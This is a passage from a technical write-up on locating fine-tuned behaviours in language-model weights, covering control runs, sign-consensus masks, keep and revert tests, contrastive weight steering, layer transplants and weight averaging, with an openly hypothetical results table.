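This removes the drift that both runs share, and using a separate control for each run avoids the shared-reference artefact. The two runs in a pair can safely share a seed, which may cancel some noise because both runs read examples in the same order.

Full fine-tuning suits this test better than LoRA, because LoRA updates can look unrelated between seeds. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* advises comparing LoRA adapters by their activations instead of their weight updates.

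Khan and colleagues could fine-tune their model in about five minutes on one consumer graphics card, so twenty-four such runs would take about two hours.

### An opposite in place of a neutral control

Contrastive weight steering replaces the neutral control with a run that learns the opposite behaviour. Researchers instruct a model to show a trait such as sycophancy in one set of answers and its opposite in another. They fine-tune one copy of the model on each set, without the instructions, and subtract the second copy's weights from the first's. Adding the difference to a model's weights strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

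In tests of sycophancy on unfamiliar kinds of question, this worked better than adding a direction to the model's activations, especially for changing the content of answers and not only their tone. The cosine between such a weight difference and another fine-tune's update also helped to identify models trained on data that causes broad misalignment, with a few exceptions.

A control run trained on the opposite behaviour could make the behaviour easier to find. If the behaviour run moves the weights by b and the control moves them by −b, their difference contains 2b instead of b, which quadruples the signal's squared length without adding noise. With a neutral control, signal made up about 3% of the squared length of Khan and colleagues' specialist differences, and an exact opposite would raise that to about 11%. But few behaviours have an exact opposite, and steering with a whole difference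 does not show which of its entries matter.

### Building the mask and applying it

With the twelve pairs trained, the test has six steps:

1. Check that every behaviour run shows the behaviour and that no control does.
2. Build consensus masks from ten of the pairs, requiring eight, nine or all ten signs of D to match.
3. In a held-out pair, count how often the signs of D at the masked entries match the signs the mask predicts. If the mask contains only lucky entries, about half will match.
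4. Start from the held-out control and give only the masked entries the values they have in its behaviour run.
5. Start from the held-out behaviour run and give only the masked entries the values they have in its control.
6. Measure the behaviour and general ability after each change, then repeat with other pairs held out.

Steps 4 and 5 are the "keep" and "revert" tests, with the control in place of the pretrained model. The control has already adapted to the format of the training data, so if the keep test fails, a lack of that adaptation is unlikely to be the reason.

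Measuring general ability matters most in the revert test. If reverting the masked entries cuts the behaviour from 95% of answers to 10%, but also cuts accuracy on a general benchmark from 70% to 35%, the behaviour may have dropped simply because the change damaged the model.

A useful further check is to run the whole procedure on the controls alone, pairing them up and treating one of each pair as a behaviour run. Any "behaviour-relevant" mask this produces is an artefact of the method. Setting the criteria for success in advance would also help. Khan and colleagues wrote down ten predictions about model merging, with numerical thresholds, before their later experiments. Seven failed, one held, one held in part, and they could not test the other.

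### Which masks to compare

A random mask of the same size shows what can be achieved without selection. It should be tried both with and without enlarging its entries, because many updates still work after DARE drops 90% of their entries and rescales the rest. If an enlarged random mask preserves the behaviour, the same result from an enlarged consensus mask is no evidence for consensus. The tests without enlargement are then more informative, since reverting a random tenth of the entries leaves nine tenths of the change in place.

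Moving all of a model's weights part of the way towards a specialist's can also preserve much of the specialist's behaviour. When Khan and colleagues moved a plain run halfway to each of four specialists, it gained 77% of the specialist's advantage on renamed options, 83% on HR requests, 33% on planted instructions and 75% on long texts. Each masked difference should therefore also be compared with the whole difference D, scaled down to the same length.

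Large entries tend to agree in sign more often, so a consensus mask could succeed merely because its entries are large. One can test for this by comparing the consensus mask with a mask of the largest entries, chosen by their average size in the ten pairs so that both masks use the same runs.

The most important comparison is with a mask matched by layer and magnitude. For each entry in the consensus mask, the researcher draws an entry outside the mask from the same weight matrix, with about the same magnitude in the held-out difference. The two masks then differ mainly in sign agreement. If nearly all of the largest entries agree in sign, it may be impossible to match them, and the data then cannot separate the effects of magnitude and agreement.

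A mask of disagreeing entries, whose signs split five to five or six to four, gives the sharpest contrast with the consensus mask. Its entries also need to match those of the consensus mask in layer and size.

### What different results would mean

The results in the table below are invented. The behaviour appears in 95% of answers from the held-out behaviour run and 5% of answers from its control. Every mask covers 10% of the entries, and general ability stays the same throughout. Each cell gives the percentage of answers with the behaviour after the keep test, then after the revert test.

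| Entries in the mask | Supports the proposal | Refutes it | Only size matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 85 / 20 | 9 / 92 | 55 / 50 |
| Largest | 45 / 60 | 30 / 75 | 70 / 35 |
| Matched by layer and magnitude | 15 / 88 | 10 / 91 | 54 / 51 |
| Disagreeing, also matched | 7 / 93 | 9 / 92 | 53 / 52 |
| Random | 8 / 92 | 8 / 92 | 8 / 92 |
| Random, enlarged tenfold | 80 / – | 80 / – | 80 / – |

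The results support the claim that the agreeing entries carry the behaviour if those entries alone produce most of it, the model largely loses it without them, and other entries of the same size in the same layers do much less. They refute the claim if the consensus mask does no better than a random mask. If only size matters, the consensus mask does much better than a random one, but equally large entries that disagree in sign do just as well, so a researcher who compared it only with random masks would wrongly conclude that sign agreement matters.

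The enlarged random mask scores 80% in all three cases, because drop-and-rescale can work whether few or many entries carry the behaviour.

If keeping only the masked entries produces the behaviour but reverting them changes little, those entries are sufficient but others can replace them, as Liao and colleagues found for one component of their chart-reading model. If reverting the masked entries removes the behaviour but keeping only them does not produce it, they probably work only together with other changes.

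A negative result may also mean that there were too few runs. The differences for Khan and colleagues' renamed-options recipe had a cosine of 0.04 between seeds. If the signal and the noise were both Gaussian, each with a constant variance across the model, ten such pairs would all agree in sign at about 0.5% of entries, compared with 0.2% by chance. In an eleventh pair, about 60% of those entries would have the predicted sign. Requiring only eight of the ten signs to match would give a mask with 15% of the entries and 23% of the signal's squared length. A random mask of the same size would contain 15% of the squared length, so the advantage would be hard to detect in the model's behaviour.

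### A sign mask used to make models forget

Two searches of the research literature found no test of this kind on runs that differ only in seed. The closest was *NegMerge* (Kim, Han and Choe, 2024), which aimed to make image models forget a category of knowledge, such as how to recognise makes of car. Task arithmetic does this by fine-tuning a model on the category and subtracting the resulting update from the original weights. But accuracy on that category after the subtraction varied by up to 15 points depending on the training settings.

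Kim and colleagues instead fine-tuned 10 to 30 models on the same data with different settings, such as learning rates and image alterations. They kept only the 5–10% of update entries whose signs agreed in every model, averaged them, and subtracted the average from the original model. They tested three sizes of CLIP on eight datasets and used ImageNet accuracy to measure what else the models forgot. The method balanced forgetting and retaining better than single updates, plain averaging or TIES-merging.

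They reasoned that entries whose signs agree across training runs come from the data, while entries whose signs conflict reflect the training settings. They compared the two kinds of entry and reported that the results support this view. This is direct evidence that a mask keeping only the entries whose signs agree in every run can be useful for changing what a model does.

This result is weaker evidence that agreement picks out the weights specific to a behaviour. Updates with a pairwise cosine of 0.5 would all have the same sign at 18% of entries with ten runs and 6% with thirty, so moderately similar updates are enough to produce agreement at 5–10% of entries. The models also shared any drift that this kind of training causes, and the mask would keep that too. The comparison did not include a mask matched to the agreeing entries in layer and magnitude, so those entries may have done well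 partly because they were larger.

The experiment also differs from a revert test because the original CLIP had never received the update. Subtracting the update pushed the weights away from the task rather than undoing anything learned in fine-tuning.

### Adding one run's update to another

If a behaviour needs the same change in every run, an update from one run should work in another. Khan and colleagues tested this by taking each specialist's difference from the first plain run and adding it to two other plain runs. They report improvements of between 56% and 119% of the specialist's advantage over the first plain run.

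This measure can be misleading because the other plain runs started at different skill levels. The last column of the table instead shows what fraction of the gap between the receiving run and the specialist the update closed.

| Skill | Receiving run | Before | After | Specialist | Reported share | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed options | Seed 1 | 37.1 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 86% | 94% |
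| Renamed options | Seed 2 | 44.8 | 80.5 | 82.3 | 72% | 95% |
| HR requests | Seed 1 | 84.2 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 72% | 73% |
| HR requests | Seed 2 | 85.7 | 89.4 | 90.8 | 56% | 73% |
| Planted instructions | Seed 1 | 88.7 | 94.3 | 95.3 | 67% | 85% |
| Planted instructions | Seed 2 | 84.9 | 89.6 | 95.3 | 56% | 45% |
| Long texts | Seed 1 | 70.4 | 92.6 | 91.5 | 88% | 105% |
| Long texts | Seed 2 | 58.8 | 88.7 | 91.5 | 119% | 91% |

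The skills transferred better by this measure than by the reported shares, especially for renamed options. The figures for HR requests and planted instructions are less certain, because the gaps were only 5 to 10 points.

The transfers worked even though most of each update was noise. Each update contained the specialist's own change, r, and noise from two other runs, which added to the receiving run's own noise. The added noise could explain why general accuracy fell in all eight cases, by 0.1 to 3.9 points.

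So r produces the skill even when combined with another run's noise. The other run might still have made a different change if it had learned the skill itself. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* shows that the seed of the source fine-tunes can matter very little even when the updates agree poorly. It used fine-tunes of other models to improve a model's recognition of satellite photographs, and the resulting accuracy of 85.8% varied by only about 0.2 points across seeds.

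A stricter test would build a mask from several seeds and transfer only the agreeing entries to another plain run. If these entries produced more of the skill than matched entries did, and reduced general accuracy less, the mask would have separated some of r from the noise.

### Replacing whole layers

Khan and colleagues also ran keep tests on whole parts of the network. In each test, they copied the specialist's values into one part of the first plain run and left the rest unchanged. The table gives the percentage of the specialist's gain that each transplant produced.

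| Part replaced | Renamed options | HR requests | Planted instructions | Long texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layers | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Top 7 of 28 main layers | 5 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Lower 14 layers and word table | 78 | 100 | 44 | 98 |
| Upper 14 layers | 72 | 17 | 22 | 19 |

The output layers contain about half of the squared difference between a specialist and the plain run, yet replacing them produced none of the gain. A mask of the largest entries in the whole model would probably include many of these weights, so it could fail even if size were a good guide within each layer. A consensus mask could also succeed only because more of its entries happen to be in the lower half. Matching the masks layer by layer avoids both problems.

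For renamed options, keeping only the changes in either half of the network preserved most of the gain. Keeping only the lower half's changes is the same as reverting those in the upper half and the output layers, so reverting either half would still leave more than 70% of the gain. A consensus mask confined to one half could therefore pass the keep test and largely fail the revert test. Planted instructions seem to need changes in both halves, but only 106 test items measured this skill, and the 95% interval for the lower half is 11% to 80%.

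### Fitting a mask to the behaviour

One can also search for the important entries directly. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* did this with RoBERTa-base on 13 language tasks. The search starts from the entries that moved most in fine-tuning. It then uses 100 steps of gradient descent to adjust which entries to keep, so as to lower the task loss of the pretrained model with only those entries changed.

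The final masks had fewer than 8,500 entries, or 0.01% of the weights. With 4,096 training examples per class, they kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's score on every task. Average scores fell from 92.0 to 91.3 on single-sentence tasks and from 84.3 to 80.9 on two-sentence tasks. At this size, the fitted masks did much better than masks of random weights or of the weights that had changed the most.

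These results show that a tiny set of entries can be enough, but not that it is the only such set. Fitting the mask may also add to the skill, because the search uses the task's own examples to choose 8,500 entries from 85 million, a choice that takes about 125,000 bits to specify. A consensus mask avoids this problem because it depends only on the signs in other runs.

The optimiser mattered too. The main experiments used plain gradient descent. For models fine-tuned on one task with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser, no comparably small mask worked unless training included a penalty on the total movement of the weights. Language models are usually trained with this kind of optimiser, so their behaviours may normally be spread over many entries.

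All the fine-tunes used the same seed, so the experiments do not show whether another seed would lead to the same entries. One could test this by fitting a mask for each of several seeds and measuring how much the masks overlap with each other and with the consensus mask. Two later methods that Kim and colleagues describe, Localize-and-Stitch and TALL Mask, select entries by magnitude, so they do not test this either.

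The researchers also retrained the pretrained model while letting only the chosen entries change. On a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, the retrained model scored 87.4, compared with 84.7 for the original graft and 88.0 for full fine-tuning. One could repeat this test with a consensus mask and a new seed. If the new run learned the behaviour no better than a run with a matched mask, the agreeing entries would have no special role in learning it.

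### Averaging runs as a filter

Averaging several runs also favours what they have in common, and it doesn't require choosing which entries to keep. Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, tested this on six BERT models that classified the sentiment of film reviews. Each model had also learned its own artificial shortcut, such as giving the label that matched a special word. The average of the six models was close to chance on the shortcuts, but it classified ordinary reviews slightly better than the separate models. When two models shared one shortcut and each had another of its own, averaging preserved the shared one. It would presumably also preserve a shortcut learned by runs that used different seeds but the same data.

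Averaging may remove unshared shortcuts simply because it shrinks the weight changes behind them. In an average of six models, a change made by only one is a sixth of its original size. Zaman and colleagues' shortcuts had already disappeared halfway between two models, whereas three of Khan and colleagues' four specialist skills survived a halfway move well. Whether a behaviour survives averaging therefore depends on how much it weakens when the change behind it shrinks, as well as on whether other models share that change.

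Memorised text faded more gradually as more models were averaged. Zaman and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on separate sets of news articles plus a shared set. They measured memorisation with a ratio that is 1 for the original model and lower for better-memorised text. Each model scored about 0.22 on its own articles. Averages of two, three and four models scored 0.48, 0.66 and 0.76 on articles that only one of the models had seen, but 0.23 to 0.24 on the shared ones.

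They also checked whether shared knowledge depends on the same weights. For two pairs of sentiment models, they measured how sensitive each model's predictions were to each weight, and compared the patterns on a scale where 0 means no overlap. The overlap was 0.81 and 0.77 for ordinary sentiment, which both models had learned, and 0.69 and 0.68 for their different shortcuts. The difference suggests that shared skills use similar weights, but even unrelated shortcuts overlapped a lot. The measure also ignores whether fine-tuning increased or decreased each weight.

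In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) averaged reward models, which score a language model's answers so that reinforcement learning can favour the better ones. In one experiment, they swapped 25% of the preference labels and trained two models on the same data in different orders. The model with averaged weights reproduced fewer of the swapped labels than the two models' averaged predictions did, and it was slightly more accurate on summaries from other language models.

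Both runs had the same wrong labels available, so even errors in shared data need not lead to the same weight changes in every run. This somewhat supports the premise that incidental changes vary between runs, at least when they come from memorising individual examples. A shortcut that works on many examples is more likely to recur across runs.

Ramé and colleagues explain the result with a simplified two-layer network, in which the first layer detects features and the second uses them. Suppose each run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging many runs' predictions gives the feature a strength of p. Averaging their weights multiplies both the feature's detection and its use by p, so its strength is p². A feature that every run learns keeps its full strength, while one that a fifth of the runs learn falls to 0.04, compared with 0.2 when averaging predictions. With L layers the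 strength would be p to the power L, and Ramé and colleagues compare this effect to an AND-mask.

The argument applies only to features that some runs learn and others miss, so averaging cannot replace control runs for removing drift that all runs share.
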